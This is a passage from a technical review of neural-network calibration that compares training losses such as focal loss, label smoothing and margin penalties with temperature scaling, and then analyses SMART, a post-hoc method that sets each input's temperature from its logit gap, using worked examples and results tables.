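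These baselines look weak. Temperature scaling is one of them, so it had an ECE of at least 4.4 per cent, about three times the figure that Tao and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy on that dataset was 86.4 per cent, while a standard ResNet-50 reaches 95 per cent. Ray and Srivastava show that cross-entropy with temperature scaling can give good calibration without an additional loss, which is consistent with the other results here. But the ten methods they compare do not include label smoothing, focal loss or a penalty on the gap, so the comparison offers no direct evidence about losses that act on the gap.

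### What each approach costs

In tests by Guo, Tao and colleagues, fitting a temperature to an ImageNet ResNet-50 took 2.4 seconds. More elaborate post-hoc methods can be much slower. A grid search for a separate temperature for each of the 1,000 classes took an hour and a half.

Retraining takes far more compute than temperature scaling. The standard CIFAR recipe trains for 350 epochs on 45,000 images, which requires nearly 16 million forward and backward passes, counted per image. Temperature scaling needs one forward pass on each of 5,000 validation images. Tuning widens the difference because each new margin or focal exponent requires another training run. Trying five margins on CIFAR-10 would take 1,750 epochs.

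The comparison is closer for someone who has to train a network anyway, because the margin penalty and the focal weights use only logits that the network already computes and so add almost nothing to each training step. If a setting from an earlier project works, using these losses takes almost no extra work. On CUB-200, for example, with a margin taken from Tiny-ImageNet and no validation images, the loss of Liu and colleagues lowered ECE from 6.75 to 2.78 per cent and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Temperature scaling reached a lower ECE, but it needs labelled examples that the network has not been trained on.

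Users of a released model may lack the training data or computing power to retrain it, which often leaves post-hoc correction as the only option. If the data change after deployment, a few thousand new labels are enough to fit a new temperature, while a network whose calibration depends on its training loss would have to be retrained.

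## Does a calibration loss still help once temperature scaling is applied as well?

Suppose a network trained with a calibration loss outputs the same logits as one trained with the NLL, except that every logit is multiplied by a constant $c$. Its fitted temperature is then also $c$ times as large, so the scaled probabilities are identical. A loss that only shrinks every gap by a common factor therefore adds nothing to temperature scaling. To help after scaling, a loss has to change something that a temperature cannot: accuracy, the relative size of the gaps on different inputs, or the way probability is divided among the classes below the top one.

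In the CIFAR-10 results of *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025), a calibration gain from an optimiser, rather than a loss, disappears after temperature scaling. OrthoGrad is meant to stop training from lowering the loss by merely scaling up the outputs. Its networks had an ECE of 16.1 per cent, against 16.8 for ordinary gradient descent, and needed a temperature of 2.66 instead of 2.80. After temperature scaling, both methods had an ECE of 1.5 per cent and the same Brier score. The paper nonetheless describes the gain as surviving temperature scaling.

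### When a cap removes information

Capping the gap can make calibration worse after temperature scaling. Suppose a two-class network trained with the NLL has a logit gap of 2 on blurred photographs, 7 on ordinary ones and 12 on clear ones. It is badly overconfident, but a temperature of 3.5 corrects all three groups. If a margin loss instead limits every gap to 6, the ordinary and clear photographs both have a gap of 6, and they get the same confidence at any temperature.

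| Photographs | Accuracy | Gap, no cap | Confidence at T = 3.5 | Gap, capped | Confidence at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.64 | 2 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 7 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Clear | 0.97 | 12 | 0.97 | 6 | 0.92 |

If the three groups are equally common, minimising NLL on the capped network gives a T of about 2.5. This is a compromise, because the blurred photographs need 3.5 and the others about 2.4. The resulting ECE is 2.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without the cap.

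The damage does not always increase ECE. Without the blurred photographs, a T of 2.4 would give the capped network a confidence of 0.925 on every image. That equals its overall accuracy, so its ECE would be zero, but its NLL would be 0.266, compared with 0.251 for the uncapped network after temperature scaling.

If training with the NLL pushes easy and hard photographs to the same gap between the top two classes, a calibration loss that keeps their gaps different has an advantage that temperature scaling cannot match.

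### Better before scaling, worse after

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether calibration losses keep their advantage after post-hoc correction. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and an eight-layer text network on 20 Newsgroups. They compared the NLL with label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the logits' absolute values. The table shows ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

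| Dataset | NLL | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03, 0.72 | 1.84, 1.35 | 1.85, 1.22 | 1.01, 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43, 0.95 | 2.72, 2.54 | 2.93, 2.71 | 3.00, 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53, 1.35 | 2.27, 1.37 | 8.07, 3.92 | 2.34, 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82, 3.11 | 5.85, 5.22 | 13.31, 2.71 | 3.82, 3.77 |

The NLL had the highest ECE on every dataset before temperature scaling, but the lowest afterward on all but 20 Newsgroups, where the L1 penalty did better. Some of its leads are negligible, such as 0.02 points over label smoothing on CIFAR-100. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, the NLL had the lowest ECE on all four datasets.

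After temperature scaling, the CIFAR-10 networks trained with label smoothing and the L1 penalty were still overconfident on their least certain predictions, as the capped network was on blurred photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the networks losing information about how hard each example is. They counted a training image as learned from the epoch after which the network classified it correctly for the rest of training. With the NLL, images learned early had noticeably different top logits from images learned late. With label smoothing and the L1 penalty, the top logits fell in a narrow range and the two groups overlapped. This evidence is indirect because it comes from training images and because the top logit alone does not determine the gap between the top two classes.

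The design also favoured the NLL after scaling, because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each loss by its ECE on the test set before scaling and kept it for the comparison afterwards. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves, for a simplified model of regularised logistic regression, that the strength that minimises calibration error differs from the one that minimises refinement error. The best strength before scaling is therefore unlikely to be the best after it.

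The choice of smoothing strength probably made little difference to the conclusion about label smoothing. Wang and colleagues tried five strengths, and stronger smoothing gave a higher ECE even with the best possible temperature for the test set. The choice of exponent may have mattered more for focal loss. The chosen exponent of 5 reduced accuracy from 64.6 to 60.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9 to 59.2 per cent on 20 Newsgroups. With an exponent of 1, focal loss had the lowest ECE after scaling on 20 Newsgroups.

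### Inverse focal loss and a rerun

These results led Wang and colleagues to try the opposite of regularisation. Negative weights on label smoothing or the L1 penalty ruined accuracy or made training fail, even when the weights were very small. They had more success with inverse focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by $(1+p_y)^\gamma$ and so gives more weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. On a confident, correct prediction, it multiplies the NLL gradient by about $2^\gamma$. With γ = 1 and freely moving logits, a memorised example's gap is larger by log 2, or 0.69, than after the same number of steps with the NLL. As expected, inverse focal loss usually had a higher ECE than the NLL before scaling. After scaling, its ECE was lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN. With histogram binning, it beat the NLL only on CIFAR-100.

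Tao and colleagues included inverse focal loss in their tests of dual focal loss. They report that inverse focal loss had the best ECE after temperature scaling in only one of ten combinations of dataset and network, and conclude that it makes a model harder to calibrate. The next table shows their results averaged over the ten combinations, and how often each loss had a lower ECE than the NLL when both were scaled.

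| Loss | Average ECE before scaling (%) | Average ECE after scaling (%) | Better than NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 12.3 | 2.8 | – |
| Brier score | 5.1 | 2.9 | 4 of 10 |
| MMCE | 11.1 | 2.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Label smoothing | 6.8 | 3.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Inverse focal | 11.9 | 2.6 | 6 of 10 |
| Focal | 3.5 | 1.7 | 10 of 10 |
| Dual focal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 10 of 10 |

Inverse focal loss compared poorly with focal and dual focal loss, but it was slightly better than the NLL on average. It also beat the NLL in six of the eight CIFAR combinations, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results. With one random seed and such small differences, neither paper shows a reliable benefit.

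The larger disagreement is about ordinary focal loss. After scaling, it did worse than the NLL on all four of Wang and colleagues' datasets but better in all ten of Tao and colleagues' combinations. Tao and colleagues used larger networks, an exponent of 3 for most examples, and validation ECE to choose the temperature. On CIFAR, their focal networks were about as accurate as the NLL ones. Focal loss may therefore help after scaling when it is mild enough not to reduce accuracy, but no experiment here varies these factors separately.

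Dual focal loss has the lowest average. Its fitted temperature was 1.0 in every case, so scaling changed neither its results nor its lead over the scaled NLL networks.

### Label smoothing under distribution shift

The evidence against label smoothing is more consistent. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) trained EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE at every severity, though the best amount varied. After scaling with a temperature fitted to clean held-out photographs, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. The results for ResNets were similar.

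Minderer and colleagues conclude that smoothing lowers confidence much as a temperature does, but without fitting the amount to the data. That explains why its advantage disappears, but not why smoothing ends up worse. A possible reason, from Xia and colleagues' analysis, is that smoothing lowers the top logit more on predictions that are likely to be right, which brings correct and incorrect predictions closer together.

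### The margin loss after scaling

Margin-based label smoothing seems to avoid this problem. When Liu and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the networks trained with their loss, those networks had a lower ECE than the scaled NLL networks on CUB-200 and 20 Newsgroups. Their ECE had been higher than that of the scaled NLL networks before they were scaled themselves.

| Dataset | NLL, scaled (%) | Label smoothing, scaled (%) | Focal, scaled (%) | Margin loss, raw (%) | Margin loss, scaled (%) |
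|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 2.45 | 2.78 | 1.72 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 3.01 | 3.69 | 3.33 | 5.40 | 2.09 |

Liu and colleagues report that their loss also has the lowest ECE after temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with fitted temperatures close to 1. Its lead of 0.28 points on CUB-200 could easily be due to chance because the test set is so small. The lead on 20 Newsgroups is larger. Focal loss again has mixed results, beating NLL after scaling in three of the six combinations of dataset and network.

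A cap may do less harm in practice than in the example above because it affects only predictions with large gaps. In that example, the network was right on only 88 per cent of the photographs with a gap of 7. If a real network is right on 99 per cent of images just above the cap and 99.9 per cent of those far above it, treating them alike does little harm. Label smoothing affects every prediction, including the uncertain ones, for which differences in the gap matter most. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

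*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) uses a loss that penalises the average calibration error during training. Temperature scaling gave comparable calibration and left the segmentations unchanged. The paper's main argument for the loss is that it needs no calibration set, so all the scarce medical data can go into training. The paper also suggests using the loss and temperature scaling together.

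### Classes that overlap

There is a theoretical case in which temperature scaling must fail and a change in training can succeed. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider classes whose examples share part of the input space, so that the same photograph could belong to either of two classes. Their theorem assumes that:

- The K classes are about equally common, and a fixed share of them overlap with at least one but only a few others.
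- The network has memorised the training set. On each training example, the true class's logit is more than log K above every other logit, and the remaining logits are within a constant of each other.
- The true class's logit hardly changes in a small neighbourhood of many training examples.
- The training set is much larger than the number of classes.

Let $s$ be the fraction of an overlapping class that lies in the shared region. Chidambaram and Ge measure error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the scaled predictions. They prove that, for some constant $c$, this error is at least

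$$c\,\left(s-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\log K$$

The bound holds even if the temperature is fitted to the true probabilities. Assigning every class a probability of 1/K gives an error of at most log K. So with many classes and substantial overlap, the scaled network is no better than random guessing, up to a constant factor.

A calculation with 100 classes shows why. Suppose a photograph in the shared region is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the network has memorised a similar photograph labelled "cat". It gives "cat" a much higher logit than the other 99 classes, whose logits are nearly equal. A temperature can lower the probability of "cat" to 0.5, but it spreads the remaining 0.5 almost evenly over the other 99 classes, so "dog" gets only 0.005. The expected NLL is 2.99, while the correct probabilities would give 0.69. The difference is half of log 99, so it grows with the number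 of classes.

In this example the confidence of 0.5 is correct, so ordinary ECE would show no error. The error is in the runner-up's probability, and it depends on the assumption that the network scores all the wrong classes about equally. A real network may well rank "dog" above "lorry". Chidambaram and Ge measured average logit gaps of about 14 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100 training images. These gaps support the assumption of a large lead, but not the assumption that the wrong classes score about equally.

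The training change that succeeds is a form of Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of images and averages their labels with the same weights. The proof uses d-Mixup, which averages d + 1 nearby examples, where d is the input dimension. A point in the region where cats and dogs overlap can then be an average of both, so training gives both classes a substantial probability. Under further assumptions, including wide spacing between classes that do not overlap, the error stays below a constant regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap. Mixup changes the data rather than penalising the gap between the top two classes, so the theorem does not show that a gap loss would succeed.

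Chidambaram and Ge also trained a ResNeXt-50, another convolutional network, with some labels switched between paired classes to create overlap. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels switched, test NLL was 5.95 with temperature scaling and 1.77 with ordinary Mixup, which averages two images. But an extremely high temperature gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 and an NLL of 2.30, so a temperature fitted properly on representative data should not do much worse. Either the fitting stopped too early or the calibration data differed greatly from the test data. The experiment therefore makes temperature scaling look worse than it is.

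### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

Comparing training losses after temperature scaling amounts to comparing the refinement error of the resulting models, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. Temperature scaling can make only a few of the possible corrections, but the loss that remains after it is a quick estimate of refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* therefore proposes fitting a temperature after each epoch, keeping the model with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and calibrating that model. Across several architectures and types of data, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch by unscaled validation loss.

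A calibration loss can be judged in the same way, by its NLL after scaling. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (October 2026) applies this test to a training method designed to make prediction errors vary less between similar inputs. After temperature scaling, the method had a lower NLL than ordinary training in all eleven settings. With a ResNet-50, its NLL was about 6 per cent below that of the best competing method on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For methods that lower confidence directly, the paper reports that a single temperature can recover much of their advantage in ECE. The NLL results are good evidence that training can improve on temperature scaling alone, but the method tested does not limit the top-two gap.

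Refinement can also mean how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) measures this with AUC, which it defines as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Its method, RefCal, first trains the network's internal representation to bring images of the same class together and push different classes apart. It then freezes the representation and trains a classifier on it with a calibration loss.

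The table shows accuracy, AUC and ECE in per cent for a ResNet-50, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100-LT is a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

| Training | CIFAR-100-LT | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 47.6, 94.0, 21.7 | 73.9, 98.3, 6.0 |
| Label smoothing | 47.8, 92.1, 9.2 | 74.7, 98.3, 11.0 |
| RefCal with label smoothing | 58.9, 96.7, 8.8 | 75.8, 99.1, 9.2 |
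| Margin loss | 48.1, 93.0, 8.4 | 75.9, 98.5, 4.8 |
| RefCal with margin loss | 58.8, 96.6, 8.6 | 75.9, 99.1, 8.5 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, label smoothing and the margin loss more than halved ECE but lowered AUC, as one would expect if they compress differences between inputs. On ordinary CIFAR-100, the margin loss slightly raised AUC. RefCal improved AUC in all four comparisons, but with the margin loss on CIFAR-100 it raised ECE from 4.8 to 8.5 per cent. Temperature scaling might correct this increase, but the paper does not report results for that combination.

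Its results for temperature scaling are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-100-LT, the temperature-scaled NLL network has an ECE of 28.3 per cent, which is higher than the unscaled network's, and its accuracy is two points lower. Since temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, the two rows must describe different networks.

### A gap-based correction on top of six losses

Guo, Tao and colleagues combined six training losses with SMART, their post-hoc method that sets a temperature for each input from its logit gap. The table shows ECE in per cent, averaged over four network architectures with five runs each.

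| Training loss | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 4.1 | 0.51 | 18.2 | 1.30 |
| Brier score | 1.8 | 0.56 | 6.0 | 0.87 |
| MMCE | 4.5 | 0.48 | 16.7 | 1.15 |
| Label smoothing | 2.8 | 0.42 | 9.1 | 1.19 |
| Focal, varying γ | 1.6 | 0.47 | 4.9 | 0.95 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 5.0 | 0.85 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE for every loss and network, and nearly removed the differences between losses. On CIFAR-100, the spread between the best and worst loss shrank from 13 points to less than half a point. NLL still has the highest average ECE there, but the remaining differences are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. For example, the paper reports an ECE after scaling of 0.99 per cent for the NLL-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 in this comparison and 1.37 per cent in another. The averages are also close to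 the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network would show by chance, so little measurable error is left.

Label smoothing was the worst loss after ordinary temperature scaling in Tao and colleagues' tests, but here it is no worse than the others. A temperature that varies with the gap can undo uneven compression, as long as different inputs still have different gaps. Comparing the six losses by NLL after the same correction would show whether smoothing lost information, which ECE cannot show.

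## Can the gap be used to set the temperature after training?

A single temperature cannot correct a network that is overconfident only on some inputs. A post-hoc method can compute a separate temperature for each input without changing the predicted class. SMART, which Guo, Tao and colleagues applied on top of six training losses, computes each temperature from the logit gap alone.

### Earlier input-dependent temperatures

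Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) introduced parameterised temperature scaling (PTS) in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*. PTS uses a small neural network to set a temperature for each input from its ten largest logits. The network has two hidden layers of five units and 91 parameters. The ten logits include the top two, so PTS could in principle learn to use the gap between them.

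Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, set the temperature using the classifier's internal features instead of its logits. They object that a temperature above 1 lowers confidence on both correct and incorrect predictions. Their method fits a generative model that groups the features of each class around its own centre. On CIFAR-10, misclassified and badly calibrated examples tended to lie far from these centres. A second small network therefore computes a temperature for each input from its likelihood under each class.

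Joy and colleagues fit both networks on held-out data, because memorised training examples would push every temperature towards 0. They train the temperature with the NLL. The method takes less than a minute to train on most datasets, but it needs access to the features, which users of a released model may not have.

### How SMART works

SMART replaces these inputs with one number:

1. Subtract the second-largest logit from the largest to get the gap $m$.
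2. Pass $m$ through a network with 16 hidden units to get a temperature:
$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 m + b_1), \qquad T = \text{softplus}(W_2 h + b_2) + 0.1$$
3. Divide all the input's logits by $T$ and apply softmax.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and softplus turns any number into a positive one, so $T$ is always above 0.1. The hidden layer has 16 weights and 16 offsets, and the output has 16 weights and one offset. That makes 49 parameters, however many classes there are. Fitting them for an ImageNet ResNet-50 took 23 seconds.

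The correct temperature can rise or fall as the gap grows. On ImageNet, it rose almost linearly for a ResNet-50 but followed a U shape for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It can rise even when predictions with small gaps are the most overconfident. Suppose a two-class network is right 67 per cent of the time at a gap of 1 and 99 per cent of the time at a gap of 10. It is overconfident by six points at the smaller gap and one point at the larger, but the correct temperatures are 1.4 and 2.2.

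### Bounds on the temperature

Guo, Tao and colleagues justify using the gap by asking which temperatures could give an input a chosen confidence $\hat p$. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

$$\sum_{k \ne \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_k)/T} = \frac{1}{\hat p} - 1 = S$$

The runner-up contributes $e^{-m/T}$ to the sum. Each other class contributes at most as much, because its logit is no higher. With K classes, $S$ therefore lies between $e^{-m/T}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m/T}$, and taking logarithms gives

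$$\frac{m}{\log\bigl((K-1)/S\bigr)} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{m}{\log(1/S)}$$

For a gap of 3, ten classes and a target of 0.8, $S$ is 0.25, and the temperature must lie between 3/log 36, or 0.84, and 3/log 4, or 2.16. It is at the lower end if all nine other classes tie for second place, and near the upper end if the runner-up has almost all the remaining probability. With two classes, the bounds coincide. With more than two classes and a target of 0.5 or less, there is no upper bound.

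The top logit alone gives no bound on the temperature. Suppose it is 6 and the other nine logits are equal. A confidence of 0.8 requires a temperature of 0.03 if the others are 0.1 lower than the top logit, and 28 if they are 100 lower.

The paper states that the interval narrows as the gap grows, but under its own formula the interval widens, because its width is proportional to $m$. In this example, the upper end is always 2.6 times the lower end.

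The original confidence, which the proof leaves out, would bound the temperature more tightly than the gap does. If a ten-class network gives an input a confidence of 0.9, lowering it to 0.8 requires a temperature between 1.23 and 1.58. The bounds therefore support using the gap instead of the top logit, but not instead of the confidence. They also assume that the target confidence is known, and finding that target is the hard part of calibration.

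For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Guo, Tao and colleagues found that predictions with similar confidence tended to be more underconfident when the gap was large. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (Zhan and Shen, 2026) provides independent evidence from ResNet-50 networks. Zhan and Shen grouped CIFAR-100 test images by top logit and split each group at its median probability gap. Among images with a top logit between 10 and 11, the network was overconfident by 18.1 points in the half with smaller gaps and by 4.3 points in the half with larger gaps. However, images with the same top logit can differ in confidence, so this comparison does not show that the gap adds information beyond confidence.

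SMART also doesn't use the logits below the runner-up. With ten classes and a gap of 3, confidence can be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.95, but SMART gives all these inputs the same temperature. Guo, Tao and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a simple method that needs little data, and warn that the gap may be too coarse when many classes are plausible.

### Can lowering NLL make calibration worse?

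SMART's network could be fitted by minimising NLL, like an ordinary temperature. Guo, Tao and colleagues argue against this. Suppose we slightly lower the temperature for all inputs whose gaps fall within some range, which raises their confidence. With two classes, the NLL changes in proportion to the average of

$$(p - r)\,g$$

over those inputs, where $p$ is the confidence, $r$ the true probability that the prediction is right, and $g$ the scaled gap. Underconfident inputs make this average negative and overconfident ones make it positive. If the underconfident inputs outweigh the others, the NLL falls even though the overconfident inputs become more overconfident.

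For any number of classes, the paper proves that this happens when

$$\rho_U\,\gamma_{\min}\,\mu_U \;>\; \gamma_{\max}\,(\rho_O\,\mu_O + \mu_{\text{rest}}) + \Delta\,\mu_A$$

Here $\mu_U$ and $\mu_O$ are the shares of inputs that lie in the range and are clearly underconfident and clearly overconfident, respectively. The share in the range that are neither is $\mu_{\text{rest}}$, and the total share in the range is $\mu_A$. The average errors are $\rho_U$ and $\rho_O$, the scaled gaps run from $\gamma_{\min}$ to $\gamma_{\max}$, and $\Delta$ is the limit on how far apart the scaled logits below the top one can be.

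With more than two classes, this condition is hard to meet. Since $\mu_A$ is at least $\mu_U$, it requires $\rho_U\gamma_{\min}$ to exceed $\Delta$. If the underconfidence is 10 points and the smallest scaled gap is 5, all the logits below the top one must lie within 0.5 of each other. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict can occur even when it isn't met.

The proof also leaves open whether the smooth calibration error, the paper's measure of calibration, grows or shrinks. This error is the largest weighted average difference between correctness and confidence, over all weightings that vary smoothly with confidence. The proof shows that the average grows for one such weighting, which concentrates on overconfident predictions, but a different weighting may produce the largest average.

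A change that lowers NLL can still raise ECE. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.9 on a fifth of its inputs, and a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.79 on the rest. Widening every gap by 5 per cent lowers NLL from 0.5217 to 0.5213 but raises ECE from 6.8 to 7.6 per cent. This happens because NLL gives more weight to the large error on the smaller group, while ECE counts every point of error equally.

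*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that a single temperature in a two-class problem leaves refinement error unchanged. The whole fall in NLL here therefore comes from lower calibration error as measured by the NLL.

Guo, Tao and colleagues also trained SMART's network with the NLL for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. The NLL fell throughout the 80 epochs, but ECE began to rise after epoch 30. By the end, the NLL was 15 per cent lower than at epoch 30 and ECE was 8 per cent higher. The relative rise in ECE is modest, and someone who judges by a proper loss such as the NLL would prefer the network from the end of training.

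### The smoothed objective

SMART instead minimises a version of the soft-binned ECE of Karandikar and colleagues. In each bin, it replaces the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, $|d|$, with

$$\sqrt{d^2 + \delta^2} - \delta, \qquad \delta = 0.001$$

For a difference of 0.05, the smoothed absolute value is 0.049, so larger errors count almost as much as before. Near zero, a smooth curve replaces the corner, so the gradient shrinks gradually to zero instead of jumping between −1 and 1. On ViT-B/16, training converged faster than with the unsmoothed version and avoided its late oscillations.

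The paper proves that a related objective plus a constant is an upper bound on the smooth calibration error, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much, so the case for SMART's objective depends on experiments. With the chosen settings, the constant can be as large as 0.19. A bound for the version that SMART minimises needs further terms. One of these terms averages 0.32 in a bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, although the calibration error there is zero.

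One objection is that ECE, even when smoothed, is not a proper loss. Suppose a two-class network is right 80 per cent of the time and SMART learns the temperature $T = m/1.39$. Every scaled gap is then 1.39 and every confidence is 0.8. The objective is almost zero, but confidence no longer separates easy inputs from hard ones. A single temperature could not make every confidence the same, but SMART can come close because its temperature can rise linearly with the gap, as it did for the ResNet-50.

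Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that averaging within bins can hide wrong predictions made with high confidence. Their method identifies predictions that are probably wrong and lowers their confidence separately.

Guo, Tao and colleagues agree that ECE is not proper, but reply that proper losses measure more than calibration, so their results can differ from those of ECE. They intend SMART to make confidence reliable and do not claim that it gives the best probabilities on every score. On CIFAR-100, SMART lowered ECE for all eight networks trained with focal loss but raised NLL for six of them, by up to 0.011.

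Berta and colleagues take the opposite view in *CalArena* and rank methods by a proper loss, because it also measures any damage to refinement. By that standard, SMART made those six networks slightly worse. The reply would be more convincing for a method that couldn't change which inputs get the highest confidence. *CalArena* doesn't settle the matter, because it includes neither SMART nor PTS.

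### Results on ImageNet and shifted data

This table shows ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, here at the highest severity, and ImageNet-LT is the paper's long-tailed variant of ImageNet. "Spline" is the method of Gupta and colleagues.

| Test set | Network | No correction | Single temperature | PTS | Spline | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
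| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.65 | 2.17 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 5.62 | 3.60 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 6.39 | 3.93 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-LT | DenseNet-121 | 2.50 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 13.82 | 1.97 | 1.12 | 5.61 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-B/16 | 8.28 | 5.24 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-50 | 22.32 | 2.06 | 1.69 | 9.76 | 0.92 |
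| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-B/16 | 16.57 | 5.75 | 1.33 | 5.70 | 0.98 |

SMART clearly beats a single temperature, especially on transformers. Its lead over the spline on ordinary ImageNet is much less certain. For the ResNet-50, the difference is 0.10 points, with standard deviations of 0.12 for SMART and 0.18 for the spline. On the 40,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated network would still have an ECE of roughly 0.45 per cent by chance, so SMART leaves little error measurable by ECE.

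SMART does slightly worse in the paper's sensitivity tests with the same default settings. Its ECE there is 0.61 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 0.84 per cent for ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 result would almost remove SMART's lead over the spline.

The adaptive ECE results are also less favourable to SMART. According to the paper's text, SMART has the lowest value in 24 of 26 combinations of dataset and network, but the paper's table shows 19 wins, one tie and six losses. PTS wins three of the six, including both CIFAR-100 networks, and the spline wins the other three.

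The results on shifted data probably depend on labelled images from the shifted set, as explained earlier for sketches. The spline's 9.76 per cent on sketches is puzzling, because a flexible calibrator fitted to sketches should do much better. The methods may not all have used the same calibration images.

### How many images does it need?

Guo, Tao and colleagues describe SMART as effective with as few as 50 validation images, but they also report that every method did poorly in a test on ViT-B/32 when data were very scarce. SMART kept improving as the calibration set grew and reached the lowest error, while a single temperature stopped improving once the set was of moderate size.

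The evidence on fitting with 50 images comes mainly from the first version of the paper, *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025). It reports fitting all the ImageNet calibrators on 50 images, with an ECE of 0.61 per cent for SMART on the ResNet-50. The 2026 version reports using 20 per cent of the official validation set, or 10,000 images. But its ImageNet figures for a single temperature, PTS and the spline are the same as in 2025, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong for those methods.

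The larger number is more plausible. If a network is right 76 per cent of the time, its accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard error of six points. A method fitted to so few images could hardly keep ECE near 0.6 per cent across repeated runs.

### Is it the gap or the objective that helps?

Guo, Tao and colleagues compared the gap with other inputs by training the temperature network on those instead. The table shows ECE on ImageNet in per cent, with the gap's results from both versions of the paper. Swin-B is another vision transformer.

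| Network | Entropy | Confidence | All logits | Gap, 2025 | Gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Only the gap's results changed between the two versions. The 2026 version introduced the smoothed objective, so the results for the other inputs probably still come from the old objective. In the 2025 comparison, the gap is clearly better for ResNet-50, almost tied with confidence for ViT-B/16, and slightly behind entropy for Swin-B.

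The second test varied the objective. Each cell gives ECE in per cent for a single temperature, PTS and SMART, in that order.

| Objective | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2.04, 1.04, 0.93 | 3.73, 5.69, 3.62 |
| Brier score | 2.31, 1.88, 1.38 | 3.11, 2.57, 0.80 |
| Soft-binned ECE | 3.16, 1.88, 0.65 | 3.10, 1.15, 0.89 |
| Smoothed soft-binned ECE | 2.12, 0.94, 0.52 | 3.08, 0.77, 0.48 |

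For the ResNet-50, most of the improvement comes from letting the temperature vary, since SMART more than halves ECE even when trained with the NLL. For ViT-B/16, SMART trained with the NLL is barely better than a single temperature, so most of the improvement comes from the smoothed objective. PTS improves even more than SMART when trained with the smoothed objective instead of the NLL.

SMART trained with the Brier score, a proper loss, has an ECE of 0.80 per cent on ViT-B/16, slightly better than when it is trained with soft-binned ECE without smoothing. Proper losses are therefore still worth considering, despite the poor results with the NLL.

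### Later rivals

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, set the temperature from the rank of a prediction's confidence:

$$T = a(1-q) + b$$

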